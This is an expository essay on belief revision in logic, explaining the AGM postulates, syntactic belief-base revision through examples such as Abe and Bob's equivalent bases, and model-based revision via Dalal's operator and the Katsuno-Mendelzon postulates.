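# Syntactic and Semantic Belief Revision: Why Logically Equivalent Knowledge Bases Can Call for Different Revisions

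## Beliefs as sets of sentences and the AGM rules for changing them

Belief revision is the branch of logic and epistemology that studies how a reasoner should change beliefs on learning something that contradicts them. Theorists usually write the beliefs as sentences of a formal language and work out which sentences should remain after the change. A set of sentences that records what a person or a computer system believes is a *knowledge base*. Two knowledge bases can contain different sentences and still have exactly the same consequences. On a semantic theory, a reasoner must revise both in the same way because both describe the world in the same way. On a syntactic theory, the particular sentences also matter, so the two revisions may differ.

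Belief revision took shape as a field in the 1980s from two older lines of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces one to computer scientists who needed procedures for updating databases, and the other to philosophers, above all Isaac Levi, who wanted to know what makes a change of mind rational. Most later work starts from the AGM theory, named after the initials of Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who set it out in *On the logic of theory change* (1985).

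In an example from *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals 2026), someone believes that John comes from Portugal, that Pedro comes from Massaguassú and that the two men are compatriots, and infers that Massaguassú is in Portugal. The person then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil and must give up at least one of the three original beliefs, but the sentences alone don't determine which.

### Sentences, models and consequence

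An *atom* is a sentence with no logical connectives, such as p, "the ferry is running", or q, "the bridge is open". Connectives build longer sentences from atoms: ¬p ("not p"), p ∧ q ("p and q"), p ∨ q ("p or q, or both"), p → q ("if p then q") and p ↔ q ("p exactly when q"). Whether a compound sentence is true depends only on which of its atoms are true, so a table can cover every case.

| p | q | ¬p | p ∧ q | p ∨ q | p → q | p ↔ q |
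|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | false | false | true | true |

The conditional p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Philosophers dispute whether this captures the English "if" (*Propositional Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023), but belief revision theory mostly uses this reading.

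Each row of the table is a *model*, or possible world, which assigns true or false to every atom. Two atoms give four models, and n atoms give 2ⁿ. A sentence is a *consequence* of a set of sentences if it is true in every model in which all members of the set are true. The members of {p, p → q} are all true only in the top row, where q is also true, so q is a consequence of the set. A set with no model is inconsistent, and every sentence follows from it because there is no model in which the set is true and the sentence false. A sentence that is true in every model, such as p ∨ ¬p, is a tautology.

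Two sentences or sets of sentences are *logically equivalent* if they are true in the same models or, equivalently, if they have the same consequences. The sets {p, p → q}, {p, q} and {p ∧ q} are equivalent because each is true only in the top row, where p and q are both true. Infinitely many sentences can be written with two atoms, but only sixteen of them differ in meaning, one for each subset of the four rows.

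For any set A, the *logical closure* Cn(A) is the set of all its consequences. A *belief set* is a set K that contains all its consequences, so that K = Cn(K). The letter K will always stand for a belief set. Belief sets are infinite, and no actual person believes infinitely many sentences. Levi answers that a belief set contains the sentences a person's beliefs commit her to, whether or not she has drawn the conclusions, and the encyclopedia's entry on belief revision adopts this answer.

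### Adding, removing, revising

AGM distinguishes three changes to a belief set. *Expansion*, K + p, adds a sentence and removes nothing. It is defined as Cn(K ∪ {p}), where K ∪ {p} is K with p added. If K already contains ¬p, the result is inconsistent and therefore contains every sentence of the language. *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes a sentence and adds nothing. *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds a sentence and removes old beliefs as needed to keep the result consistent.

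Contraction can require removing more than the unwanted sentence, because other sentences in the belief set may imply it. Suppose a reasoner believes that the ferry is running (p) and the bridge is open (q), so that K = Cn({p, q}), and wants to give up p. Removing p alone is not enough, because K also contains p ∧ q, which implies p. Removing both still leaves p ∨ q and q → p, which together imply p. The reasoner has to remove enough sentences that the rest no longer imply p, and there is more than one way to do so.

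*Remainders* are the least destructive ways. A remainder of a set A with respect to p is a subset of A that does not imply p and that would imply p if any further member of A went back in. The notation A ⊥ p stands for the set of all such remainders. Nothing in this definition requires A to be closed. The encyclopedia works out an open example:

{p, p ∧ q, p ∨ q, p ↔ q} ⊥ p = { {p ∨ q}, {p ↔ q} }

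Neither p nor p ∧ q can be in a remainder, since each implies p by itself. Neither of the other two sentences implies p by itself, but they are both true only in the top row of the table, where p is true, so a remainder can contain one of them but not both.

The same method applies to the belief set K = Cn({p, q}). Up to equivalence it has eight members, the sentences true in the top row: p ∧ q, p, q, p ↔ q, p ∨ q, p → q, q → p and the tautology. A subset fails to imply p exactly when its members are all true in some model where p is false, and there are two such models. The members of K that are true when the ferry is idle and the bridge open are q, p ∨ q, p → q and the tautology, which make up Cn({q}). The members that are true when the ferry is idle and the bridge closed are p ↔ q, p → q, q → p and the tautology, which make up Cn({p ↔ q}). These are the two remainders. The reasoner can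 keep believing that the bridge is open or that the ferry runs exactly when the bridge is open, but not both, because q and p ↔ q together imply p.

### Choosing among remainders

A *selection function*, γ, makes the choice. Given the remainders, it returns those most worth keeping, at least one and possibly several. *Partial meet contraction* then keeps the sentences that all of the selected remainders have in common:

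K ÷ p = ⋂ γ(K ⊥ p)

Here ⋂ denotes intersection. If p is a tautology, every set implies it, so there are no remainders and K stays unchanged. In *Belief Revision Theory*, Lin motivates the construction as a series of fallbacks. A reasoner would like to keep the single best remainder. If several tie for best, she might pick one arbitrarily. If she is unwilling to do that, she can keep only what the tied remainders share.

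Revision follows by way of the *Levi identity*: to revise by p, first contract by ¬p and then add p.

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Now suppose the reasoner learns that the ferry is not running. To revise K = Cn({p, q}) by ¬p, she first contracts by ¬¬p, which is equivalent to p, so the remainders are the two just computed. There are three possible selections.

| Remainders selected | K ÷ p | K ∗ ¬p |
|---|---|---|
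| Cn({q}) | Cn({q}) | Cn({¬p, q}): the bridge is open |
| Cn({p ↔ q}) | Cn({p ↔ q}) | Cn({¬p, ¬q}): the bridge is closed |
| both | Cn({p → q}) | Cn({¬p}): no view about the bridge |

In the last row the reasoner loses every belief that the new sentence doesn't imply. This happens whenever the new sentence contradicts the belief set and the selection function returns every remainder. The sentences common to all the remainders are true in the old models and in every model of the new sentence. Adding the new sentence rules out the old models and leaves every model of the new sentence, so the old beliefs add nothing to what the new sentence implies.

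Always selecting exactly one remainder has the opposite problem. Each remainder of a belief set adds a single new model, and when the new information rules out the old models, only that one remains. A reasoner who had no opinion on whether it was raining in Lima would form one on learning that the ferry was idle. The encyclopedia calls the properties of both extremes "highly unrealistic". Sensible selections mostly lie in between, hence the word "partial".

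### The postulates

AGM also gives six basic and two supplementary postulates that any acceptable revision operation should meet. In the formulas, ∈ means "is a member of", ∉ "is not a member of" and ⊆ "is included in".

| Postulate | Formula | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ∗ p = Cn(K ∗ p) | The result contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K ∗ p | The reasoner ends up believing the new sentence. |
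| Inclusion | K ∗ p ⊆ K + p | Nothing comes in except what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ∗ p = K + p | If the new sentence does not contradict the old beliefs, the reasoner adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K ∗ p | Only a self-contradictory new sentence can lead to contradiction. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K ∗ p = K ∗ q | Equivalent new sentences have the same effect. |
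| Superexpansion | K ∗ (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K ∗ p) + q | Revising by "p and q" gives no more than revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K ∗ p, then (K ∗ p) + q ⊆ K ∗ (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with the revision by p, revising by "p and q" gives no less either. |

A revision operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if some selection function generates it through partial meet contraction and the Levi identity. It satisfies all eight if and only if the selection function always picks the best remainders according to one fixed, transitive ranking. Contraction has its own postulates, including the much-disputed recovery postulate, which says that removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything lost when it was removed.

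The two supplementary postulates constrain how revisions by different sentences relate to each other. Suppose our reasoner hears only that the ferry and the bridge are not both in service, and concludes that the ferry is idle and the bridge open. Suppose also that if she had heard only that the ferry is not running (¬p), she would have concluded that the bridge is closed. Each response is acceptable on its own, and the basic postulates allow both together, but the supplementary postulates do not. The second report is equivalent to the first together with ¬p, and she already accepted ¬p on hearing the first, so the two revisions must agree. In terms of remainders, she ranked Cn({q}) above Cn({p ↔ q}) in the first case and below it in the second.

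Not everyone accepts all of these rules. Success requires a reasoner to believe any news, however far-fetched, and self-contradictory news leaves her believing every sentence in the language. Vacuity has a subtler problem, shown by an example that Lin adapts from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she drops her beliefs about their nationalities, keeps the one about Satie, and leaves open whether Verdi and Bizet are both Italian or both French. She then learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with her current beliefs, so Vacuity requires her to keep "Satie is French" and conclude that all three are French. It seems at least as reasonable to drop the belief about Satie too, and leave open whether all three are French or Italian. Lin regards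 the case as an apparent counterexample that defenders of the rule may still be able to explain away. Part of the trouble is that the agent's belief set after the first revision doesn't record how she came by it, so it doesn't show that "Satie is French" once had the same status as the beliefs she gave up.

### Where sameness of meaning enters

Extensionality is the only one of the eight postulates that deals with logical equivalence, and it applies to the new sentence. It guarantees that learning ¬(p ∧ q) has the same effect as learning ¬p ∨ ¬q. There is no matching postulate for the old beliefs of the form "if K and K′ are equivalent, then K ∗ p = K′ ∗ p".

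AGM does not need a separate rule that logically equivalent belief sets be revised alike. If K and K′ are both closed and have the same consequences, then K = Cn(K) = Cn(K′) = K′, so a revision operation must give the same result for both. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) describes this as a convenience of working with belief sets. It is also a substantial commitment that is easy to miss, because replacing a written knowledge base with its closure erases every difference between equivalent bases before AGM's rules apply.

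This commitment becomes explicit when we represent beliefs as a single sentence instead of a logically closed set. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated the AGM postulates in that form for languages with finitely many atoms. In their version, if the beliefs φ₁ and φ₂ are equivalent, and the new information α is equivalent to β, then revising φ₁ by α must give a result equivalent to revising φ₂ by β. This is the principle of the *irrelevance of syntax*. Falakh and colleagues call it a frequent expectation but "slightly more controversial" than the requirements that revision accept the new information, stay consistent and change little.

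Logically equivalent sets can have different remainders when they are not closed under consequence. The bases {p, q} and {p, p → q} are equivalent, but with respect to q, {p, q} has the single remainder {p}, whereas {p, p → q} has two, {p} and {p → q}. Before the 1985 paper, Alchourrón and Makinson had already studied maximal subsets of a theory or, alternatively, of one of its axiomatic bases.

Even for belief sets, syntax is irrelevant only in a limited sense. A selection function belongs to a particular belief set. Bonanno (2026), in *The logic of KM belief update is contained in the logic of AGM…*, recommends the notation K ∗ p partly because it makes plain that the operation refers to one fixed K. The postulates allow two people who share that K to have different selection functions. One may keep q where the other keeps p ↔ q, and both will satisfy every postulate. AGM therefore rules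 out differences in revision that come only from how the beliefs are written, but any such difference can still arise from different preferences about which beliefs to keep.

Logic does not determine which beliefs a reasoner should prefer to keep. All three outcomes in the ferry example satisfy all eight postulates, which exclude some patterns of choice but do not settle whether the bridge is open. Every theory of revision has to add something to settle such questions. Some add an ordering of the models by closeness to the old beliefs, and others add a ranking of sentences by how firmly the reasoner holds them, known as entrenchment. Syntactic theories use the knowledge base as its author wrote it, and treat the choice of sentences as evidence of what the reasoner would rather keep.

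## Two equivalent knowledge bases that are revised differently

In the ferry example, a selection function determined which beliefs to keep. Syntactic theorists instead use the sentences the person started from. They represent a person's beliefs by a *belief base*, a set of sentences that is usually finite and not logically closed. The base contains the beliefs the person holds independently of other beliefs. Anything else that follows from the base is a *merely derived* belief, which the person holds only as long as the base supports it.

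The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with the belief that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*. This implies that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*, but people believe the second claim only because they believe the first. Someone who learns that Shakespeare did not write the play should therefore drop both beliefs. If she kept the second, she would have to conclude that Dickens wrote it.

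### Simple base revision

Suppose a person with the belief base A learns p. The remainders of A with respect to ¬p are the largest subsets of A that are consistent with p. *Simple base revision* keeps what follows from every one of them and then adds p:

A ∗ p = ⋂ {Cn(B) : B ∈ A ⊥ ¬p} + p

An equivalent test is easier to use in examples. The person ends up believing a sentence exactly when each remainder, together with p, implies it.

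In *Syntax-Based Approaches to Belief Revision* (1992), Nebel traces the rule to two papers. Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi (1983) used it to update databases, and Matthew Ginsberg (1986) used it to evaluate counterfactuals such as "if I had missed the train, I would have been late". Roughly, Ginsberg counts "if p, then q" as true when q follows from p together with each maximal subset of the background assumptions that is consistent with p.

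Simple base revision needs no selection function because it treats all remainders alike. Treating them alike would be disastrous for a belief set, as the last row of the ferry table showed. Fagin and colleagues knew of this problem, and so did Ginsberg. Nebel (1989) recounts in *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* that they concluded a theory of revision has to take account of the sentences that represent the beliefs.

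Treating all remainders alike can leave a question unsettled even when the list of beliefs is short. In an example of Nebel's, a suspect claims to have gone swimming at the beach. The investigator has seen that the sun was shining and firmly believes that anyone who swims at the beach in sunshine gets a tan, but the suspect has no tan. Any two of these three beliefs are consistent with the missing tan, but all three together are not, so there are three remainders. Simple base revision leaves open whether the suspect lied, the sun was not shining or the rule about tans failed. To conclude that the suspect lied, the investigator has to rank the rule first, her own observation second and the suspect's word last. Fagin and colleagues attached priorities of this kind to the sentences of a database, so that general rules could outrank particular facts.

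### Abe, Bob and the faulty device

The standard example of equivalent bases that call for different revisions comes from the encyclopedia. Let p now mean that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidize the steel industry, and q that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe's belief base is {p, q}. Bob's is {p, p ↔ q}, so he believes that the party will support the proposal and that Ms. Smith will vote for it exactly when the party supports it. The two bases have the same consequences, so Abe also believes p ↔ q and Bob also believes q, but only as derived beliefs.

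Both now learn that the party will not support the proposal. Abe has to give up p and can keep q, so his only remainder is {q}. He still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for the subsidy. Bob also has to give up p, but his only remainder is {p ↔ q}, which together with ¬p implies ¬q. He now believes that Ms. Smith will vote against it.

Two bases are *statically equivalent* if they have the same consequences now. They are *dynamically equivalent* if they also have the same consequences after every change. Abe's and Bob's bases are statically but not dynamically equivalent.

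Sometimes new information makes a person drop a conclusion without concluding the opposite. Nebel describes someone who believes that a device is OK (a) and that if it is OK, its output voltage is 5 volts (a → b). The person infers that the voltage is 5 volts and then learns that the device is defective. The remainder is {a → b}. This no longer supports b, and it already follows from ¬a, so the result is Cn({¬a}) and the person has no view about the voltage. Someone with the base {a, b}, which lists the voltage as a belief in its own right, would still believe that it is 5 volts.

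If we write Abe's and Bob's bases with the same letters, all three fit in one table.

| Belief base | Remainder with respect to a | After learning ¬a |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | {b} | b is true |
| {a, a → b} | {a → b} | no view about b |
| {a, a ↔ b} | {a ↔ b} | b is false |

These are the same three outcomes as in the ferry example, where a single belief set allowed all three and a selection function had to pick one. Here, each outcome comes from a different way of listing the same beliefs.

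The two bases also give different results when the new information concerns the conclusion. Suppose the person learns that the voltage is not 5 volts. With the base {a, b}, the only remainder is {a}, so the person still believes that the device is OK. With {a, a → b}, there are two remainders, {a} and {a → b}. If the person keeps {a}, the device is OK and the rule fails. If the person keeps {a → b}, the rule holds and the device is defective. Simple base revision keeps only what the two remainders have in common, so the person suspends judgment about the device. Ktari and Boujelben (2020), in *On the use of evidence theory in belief base revision*, use this pair of bases to show that such revision depends on syntax.

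Adding a conclusion to the base it was drawn from can change how that base is revised. Adding b to {a, a → b} gives {a, a → b, b}, which has the same consequences. After the news that the device is defective, {a → b, b} remains, so the belief about the voltage survives even though the only reason for it is gone. The addition makes no difference if the conclusion would have survived the revision anyway.

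### One sentence or two

The most disputed pair is {a, b} and {a ∧ b}. Suppose the news is that a and b are not both true, ¬a ∨ ¬b. For {a, b} the remainders are {a} and {b}. Combined with the news, the first implies that a is true and b is false, and the second implies the reverse. Both therefore imply that exactly one of a and b is true. The base {a ∧ b} contains a single sentence, which the news contradicts, so the only remainder is the empty set. The result is ¬a ∨ ¬b alone, which leaves open the possibility that a and b are both false.

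Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, finds it counterintuitive that such a small variation changes the result. Even Nebel, who defends revising belief bases, lists a similar result as implausible, in which a person with the base {a ∧ b} who gives up a also loses b. He says that choosing the right form for the premises is a central task to complete before any revision.

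The difference sometimes makes sense. Suppose one witness asserted both a and b, and the base records the testimony as one sentence. Learning that the testimony was false gives us a reason to distrust all of it. If two witnesses asserted one thing each, only one of them has to be wrong. But people also join sentences with "and" for brevity, and we can't tell from the formula a ∧ b why the sentences were joined.

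The result for this pair also depends on how a theorist handles ties. Ktari and Boujelben describe a stricter rule, which keeps only the sentences that occur in every remainder. The remainders {a} and {b} have no sentence in common, so under this rule revising {a, b} leaves only ¬a ∨ ¬b, just as revising {a ∧ b} does. Syntax still matters under this rule in other cases. When the news is ¬b, a person with {a, b} keeps a, but a person with {a, a → b} gives it up.

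### Wording, division and vocabulary

The word "syntax" covers three separate things in these examples. *Wording* is how a single sentence is phrased, for instance as ¬(a ∧ b) or as ¬a ∨ ¬b. *Division* is how the content is split into sentences, which differs between {a, b} and {a ∧ b}, and between Abe's base and Bob's. *Vocabulary* is the choice of which sentences to treat as atoms.

Simple base revision does not depend on how the sentences are worded. Suppose we replace each sentence in a base with a logically equivalent one. Any selection of the old sentences has the same models, and so the same consequences, as the corresponding selection of new ones. One selection therefore implies ¬p if and only if the other does, so the remainders of the two bases match up one by one. Matching remainders have the same closure, so intersecting the closures and adding p gives the same result for both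 bases. Rewording p makes no difference either, since equivalent sentences have equivalent negations. Nebel says that the "logical force" of a base's sentences matters, not the base's syntactical form.

In a later survey, *How Hard is it to Revise a Belief Base?*, Nebel (1996) sorts revision rules by how much syntax affects their results. Independence of wording is the weakest property on his list, and every rule he examines has it. He grants that it may look trivial but notes that a rule built on a weaker logic could lack it. A stricter test is whether repeating a sentence changes the result. Suppose someone lists a twice, as {a, ¬¬a, b}, and learns that a and b are not both true. The remainders are {a, ¬¬a} and {b}, and simple base revision gives "exactly one of a and b", as it did without the repetition. Some rules keep only the remainders with the most sentences, so they would keep {a,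 ¬¬a} and conclude that a is true, only because it is listed twice.

How a base is divided into sentences affects simple base revision, as every pair above shows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, remarked on this in *Notes on "On the semantics of updates in databases"* (1983), his comments on the paper by Fagin, Ullman and Vardi. He observed that if we join all the sentences of a database into one conjunction, we can no longer tell the individual components apart, and two different databases can have the same conjunction. He approved of keeping a database distinct from its closure but suspected that a good account of updating would need more structure than a list of sentences with priorities.

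Simple base revision gives the same results if we change the vocabulary. Suppose we replace the atom q with a new atom r, which means "Ms. Smith will vote with her party" and is therefore equivalent to p ↔ q. Bob's base becomes {p, r} and Abe's becomes {p, p ↔ r}, so Bob's beliefs now look simpler, whereas Abe's did before. If Abe learns ¬p, he keeps p ↔ r and infers ¬r, that Ms. Smith will vote against her party, which again means that she will vote for the subsidy. The results are the same because the rule depends only on which sentences follow from which, and translation preserves those relations. Rules that compare models by counting atoms do depend on vocabulary.

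### Three claims that cannot all be true

The story of Abe and Bob is a puzzle as well as an example, because each of the following claims is plausible.

1. Abe and Bob have the same beliefs.
2. After the same news, they should believe different things.
3. What a person should believe after some news is fixed by the person's earlier beliefs and the news.

If the two men have the same beliefs and hear the same news, and nothing else matters, they should end up with the same beliefs. Anyone who accepts two of the claims has to reject the third.

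Abe and Bob arguably have the same beliefs because their beliefs guide their answers and decisions in the same way. They are committed to the same answer to any question about how the party or Ms. Smith will act, and they have the same reasons to accept a bet on the outcome. The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed describing a system's knowledge by the actions it makes possible, whatever symbols store it, and this standard does not distinguish Abe from Bob. Isaac Levi's view of belief as commitment supports the same conclusion, since Bob's other beliefs commit him to q even if he has never considered how Ms. Smith will vote.

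A critic can reply that Abe and Bob would answer one question differently. If they were asked how Ms. Smith would vote *if* the party opposed the subsidy, Abe would say that she would vote for it and Bob that she would vote against it. Theorists who identify a person's beliefs with the belief base deny that Abe and Bob have the same beliefs, since q is in Abe's base and not in Bob's. So do those who defend *hyperintensional* theories, which distinguish between logically equivalent contents. But someone who uses belief bases doesn't have to deny this. The encyclopedia describes Abe and Bob as having different ways of holding the same beliefs. On that description, the first claim is true and the third is false, because the way someone holds a belief helps determine the revision.

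One argument that Abe and Bob should respond differently is that they may have different reasons for their views. Suppose Ms. Smith told Abe how she would vote, while Bob knows only that she always follows the party line. When the party changes its position, Abe has no reason to doubt her word, but Bob has an excellent reason to expect her to vote against the subsidy. A theory that requires them to agree must reject one of these reasonable responses. The same argument applies to the device, since it would be odd to keep believing that the voltage is 5 volts when the only reason for thinking so has gone. In a passage that Nebel quotes, Peter Gärdenfors, one of the founders of AGM, conceded that belief sets cannot express that some beliefs are reasons for others, and that intuitively the structure of reasons should count.

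Those who favor model-based revision reject this second claim. They revise the set of models in which the old beliefs are true, and that set is the same for Abe and Bob. Marianne Winslett, whom Nebel quotes, complained of a "morbid sensitivity to the syntax of the description of the world" in base revision. Jackson (1989), in *On the Semantics of Counterfactuals*, raised the related objection that logically equivalent theories could differ in their counterfactual consequences, and offered a semantics that prevents this. The coherence theory of belief provides another defense. On this theory, a reasoner aims at a consistent whole and need not discard a belief when its original justification fails. Its defenders argue that keeping track of all one's justifications would take too much mental effort. Nebel grants that this may be right in general, but thinks we usually want a problem-solving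 system to drop a conclusion when it drops the reasons for it.

The third claim rests on an idea about reasons. If Abe and Bob should respond differently, there must be something that justifies the difference. The obvious candidate is their evidence: Abe heard from Ms. Smith and Bob did not. But presumably Abe believes that he heard from her. Once we write that belief down, the two knowledge bases are no longer equivalent and the conflict disappears. If we insist that neither man has any such further belief, it is much less clear that their responses ought to differ. Dalal has a more practical reason for the same restriction. He wants the result of a revision to be reproducible, and if the result may depend only on the contents of the knowledge base, then whatever breaks ties has to be found there. (He also rules out arbitrary choices, and where several results are equally good he suggests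 keeping what they have in common.)

One objection is that people often forget where they learned something and still hold some beliefs more firmly than others. Context can matter as well. Ginsberg (1984), in *Counterfactuals*, discusses W. V. Quine's example of two statements about Caesar as a commander in the Korean War, one that he would have dropped the atom bomb and the other that he would have used catapults. A speaker who accepts all the same facts about Caesar could defend either statement, though not both at once, by holding fixed his ruthlessness for the first or his Roman weapons for the second. Ginsberg lets context determine which sentences are open to revision, and his formal method only records the choice. Supposing something is different from learning it, so the example bears only indirectly on belief revision, but it shows that one set of beliefs can support different answers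 to the same "what if" question.

AGM theorists reject the third claim, because they allow Abe and Bob to have the same belief set but different selection functions. Abe's prioritizes q over p ↔ q, and Bob's does the opposite.

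## Revising the possibilities instead of the sentences

Defenders of model-based revision think that Abe and Bob should believe the same things after hearing the same news. In their view, revision should change which possibilities a reasoner leaves open, and the sentences she used to describe them should make no difference. Dalal made this a principle, the irrelevance of syntax, which requires that revising equivalent knowledge bases by equivalent news give equivalent results.

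Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of the AGM postulates includes the same requirement, which they call R4. Here φ stands for the old beliefs, α and β for new information, and ≡ for logical equivalence.

| Postulate | Formula |
|---|---|
| R1 | φ ∗ α implies α. |
| R2 | If φ ∧ α is consistent, then φ ∗ α ≡ φ ∧ α. |
| R3 | If α is consistent, so is φ ∗ α. |
| R4 | If φ₁ ≡ φ₂ and α ≡ β, then φ₁ ∗ α ≡ φ₂ ∗ β. |
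| R5 | (φ ∗ α) ∧ β implies φ ∗ (α ∧ β). |
| R6 | If (φ ∗ α) ∧ β is consistent, then φ ∗ (α ∧ β) implies (φ ∗ α) ∧ β. |

R1 and R3 are Success and Consistency, R2 combines Inclusion and Vacuity, and R5 and R6 restate the two supplementary postulates. R4 extends Extensionality to cover the old beliefs as well as the new information.

### Reasons to ignore the sentences

On the semantic view, a person's beliefs divide the ways the world might be into those she still considers possible and those she has ruled out. {p, q} and {p, p ↔ q} divide them in the same way, since both leave only the model in which p and q are true. If news rules out that model, she has to judge which of the others is most likely to be the real one, and how she wrote down her old beliefs is not evidence about ferries or bridges. On this view, a minimal change is the smallest change in what she takes the world to be like,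 rather than the deletion of the fewest sentences.

Computer scientists have another reason, which comes from *The Knowledge Level*, Newell's (1981) presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Engineers describe a computer at several levels, such as circuits, logic gates and programs, and can mostly work at one level without thinking about those below. Newell proposed a level above the program, at which a system is described as having goals, knowledge and a body with which it can act. The system obeys one law: if it knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action. This description has "no notion of how knowledge is held". If the system stores its knowledge as logical sentences, its knowledge is everything that can be inferred from them, so logically equivalent lists of sentences amount to the same knowledge.

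Dalal applies this idea to a proposal by Hector Levesque, who characterized a knowledge base by what users can tell it and ask it. Levesque's *Tell* operation accepts only information that is consistent with the knowledge base, so Dalal adds *Revise* for information that contradicts it. A user with these operations never sees the stored sentences. If revision depended on those sentences, two systems that gave her the same answer ("yes", "no" or "unknown") to every question she could ask might still give different answers after the next contradiction, and she could not have predicted this by asking questions beforehand.

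Newell's proposal supports the irrelevance of syntax less firmly than it first appears. He regarded the knowledge level as an approximation, good for predicting that people can find their own bedrooms but poor for predicting whether they remember a telephone number they have just looked up. He also called it radically incomplete, because whole ranges of behavior can be described only in terms of symbols and the processes that work on them. Nebel points out that Newell wanted to describe the actions that knowledge makes possible and did not offer a theory of how systems manipulate knowledge. Nebel does not accept that this places belief revision outside the knowledge level altogether, though it could suggest as much, because AGM shows that a theory can cover at least part of the subject without mentioning how a system stores its beliefs.

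Dalal makes the more modest argument that joining a and b with "and" should not change the result. He notes that even Levesque's logic of explicit belief, which allows people to miss consequences of what they believe, treats {a, b} and {a ∧ b} as equivalent. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, concedes that dependence on syntax would be harmless if people could put a knowledge base into a standard form before revising it, but doubts that any guidelines for doing so would give the right results.

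Dalal also argues that results should not depend on the names of the atoms. If f is a one-to-one renaming of atoms, then renaming first and revising afterwards should give the same result as revising first and renaming afterwards:

f(K ∗ α) = f(K) ∗ f(α)

He treats this as one form of a principle he calls *fairness*. Suppose a reasoner believes that the ferry is running and the bridge is open, K = Cn({p, q}), and learns that they are not both in service. Swapping p and q changes neither K nor the new information, so it must not change the result. She therefore cannot conclude that the ferry is idle and the bridge open, because the swap would turn this into the conclusion that the ferry is running and the bridge closed. She can conclude that exactly one of them is in service, that neither is, or only that they are not both in service.

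The AGM postulates don't require fairness, so they permit the lopsided conclusion. That conclusion can also be sensible if the reasoner saw the open bridge herself but heard about the ferry from a stranger. As with Abe and Bob, writing those sources into the knowledge base would remove the conflict, because swapping p and q would then change the knowledge base.

### Dalal's operator

Dalal's own method of revision measures how far apart two models are by counting the atoms on which they differ. The smallest possible change is a change in the truth value of one atom, and every atom counts equally. To revise φ by a consistent sentence α:

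1. Start with the models of φ.
2. If α is true in at least one model in the set, keep the models in which α is true and stop.
3. Otherwise, add every model that differs from some model in the set by one atom, and return to step 2.

The surviving models are the models of α closest to the old beliefs. Suppose the old beliefs are a ∧ b and the news α is ¬a ∨ ¬b.

| a | b | Atoms that differ from the old model | Is ¬a ∨ ¬b true? |
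|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0 | no |
| true | false | 1 | yes |
| false | true | 1 | yes |
| false | false | 2 | yes |

The starting set contains only the top row, where the news is false. Widening it once adds the second and third rows, where the news is true. The result is (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (¬a ∧ b), so exactly one of a and b is true. The news is also true in the bottom row, but the procedure stops before reaching it.

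Dalal shows how to do the same calculation on sentences, without listing models. For each atom in φ, the method joins two copies of φ with "or", one with the atom replaced by "true" and the other with it replaced by "false". This removes whatever φ implied about that atom alone. For a ∧ b, removing a leaves b, and removing b leaves a. Joining these results with "or" gives a ∨ b, which is true in exactly the widened set, the first three rows of the table. Adding the news gives (a ∨ b) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬b), the same answer as before.

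Dalal's operator gives the same result for {a, b}, {a ∧ b} and {a, b, a ∧ b}. Simple base revision gives that result for {a, b} but only ¬a ∨ ¬b for {a ∧ b}. Dalal counts this uniformity in favor of his operator, which satisfies the AGM postulates and, he argues, retains more old knowledge than its rivals. By his definition, one method retains more than another if its results always imply the other's and are sometimes stronger. This can't be the only standard, because a method that broke the tie between a and b by concluding a ∧ ¬b would retain even more. Only the requirement to treat a and b equally rules that method out.

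Counting atoms can favor some conclusions over others. Dalal discusses the diagnosis of a faulty device, where an observation contradicts the old belief that every component works. Suppose that either a failure of component b alone or a joint failure of c, d and e would explain the observation. Dalal's operator selects only the failure of b, because it changes one atom instead of three. Raymond Reiter's theory of diagnosis, which doesn't count failures, gives both explanations. If c, d and e share a power supply and b almost never fails, the joint failure may well be more likely.

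### Ordering the models

Katsuno and Mendelzon found that an operator satisfies R1 to R6 if and only if it works by ranking models in the following way, though the ranking need not come from counting atoms. Each knowledge base φ gets an ordering ≤ of all the models, where m ≤ n means that m is at least as close to the old beliefs as n. The ordering is transitive, allows ties and ranks any two models against each other. The models of φ tie for first place and all other models come after them. Equivalent knowledge bases get the same ordering. Revising φ by α produces the sentence that is true in exactly the best-ranked models of α.

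We can find the ordering behind a given operator by testing models two at a time. With finitely many atoms, some sentence is true only in m and n. We revise φ by that sentence and set m ≤ n if m is a model of the result. By R1 and R3, the result has at least one of m and n as a model, so the ordering ranks every pair. By R2, the models of φ come first, and by R4, equivalent knowledge bases have the same ordering.

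The remaining postulates, R5 and R6, make the ordering transitive. Suppose m ≤ n and n ≤ o, and revise φ by the sentence true in just these three models. R5 and R6 imply that if some survivors of this revision belong to a smaller group, revising φ by the sentence for that group leaves exactly those survivors. So if m survives, it also survives revision by the sentence for m and o, which means m ≤ o. If n survives but m does not, revising by the sentence for m and n leaves only n, which contradicts m ≤ n. If only o survives, revising by the sentence for n and o leaves only o, which contradicts n ≤ o. So m must survive, and m ≤ o.

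In the ferry example, each remainder of the belief set added one model to the old one, so ranking the models is equivalent to ranking the remainders and allows the same three outcomes. Dalal's operator selects the outcome in which the bridge is open, because the model with only the ferry idle differs from the old model in one atom, while the model with both out of service differs in two.

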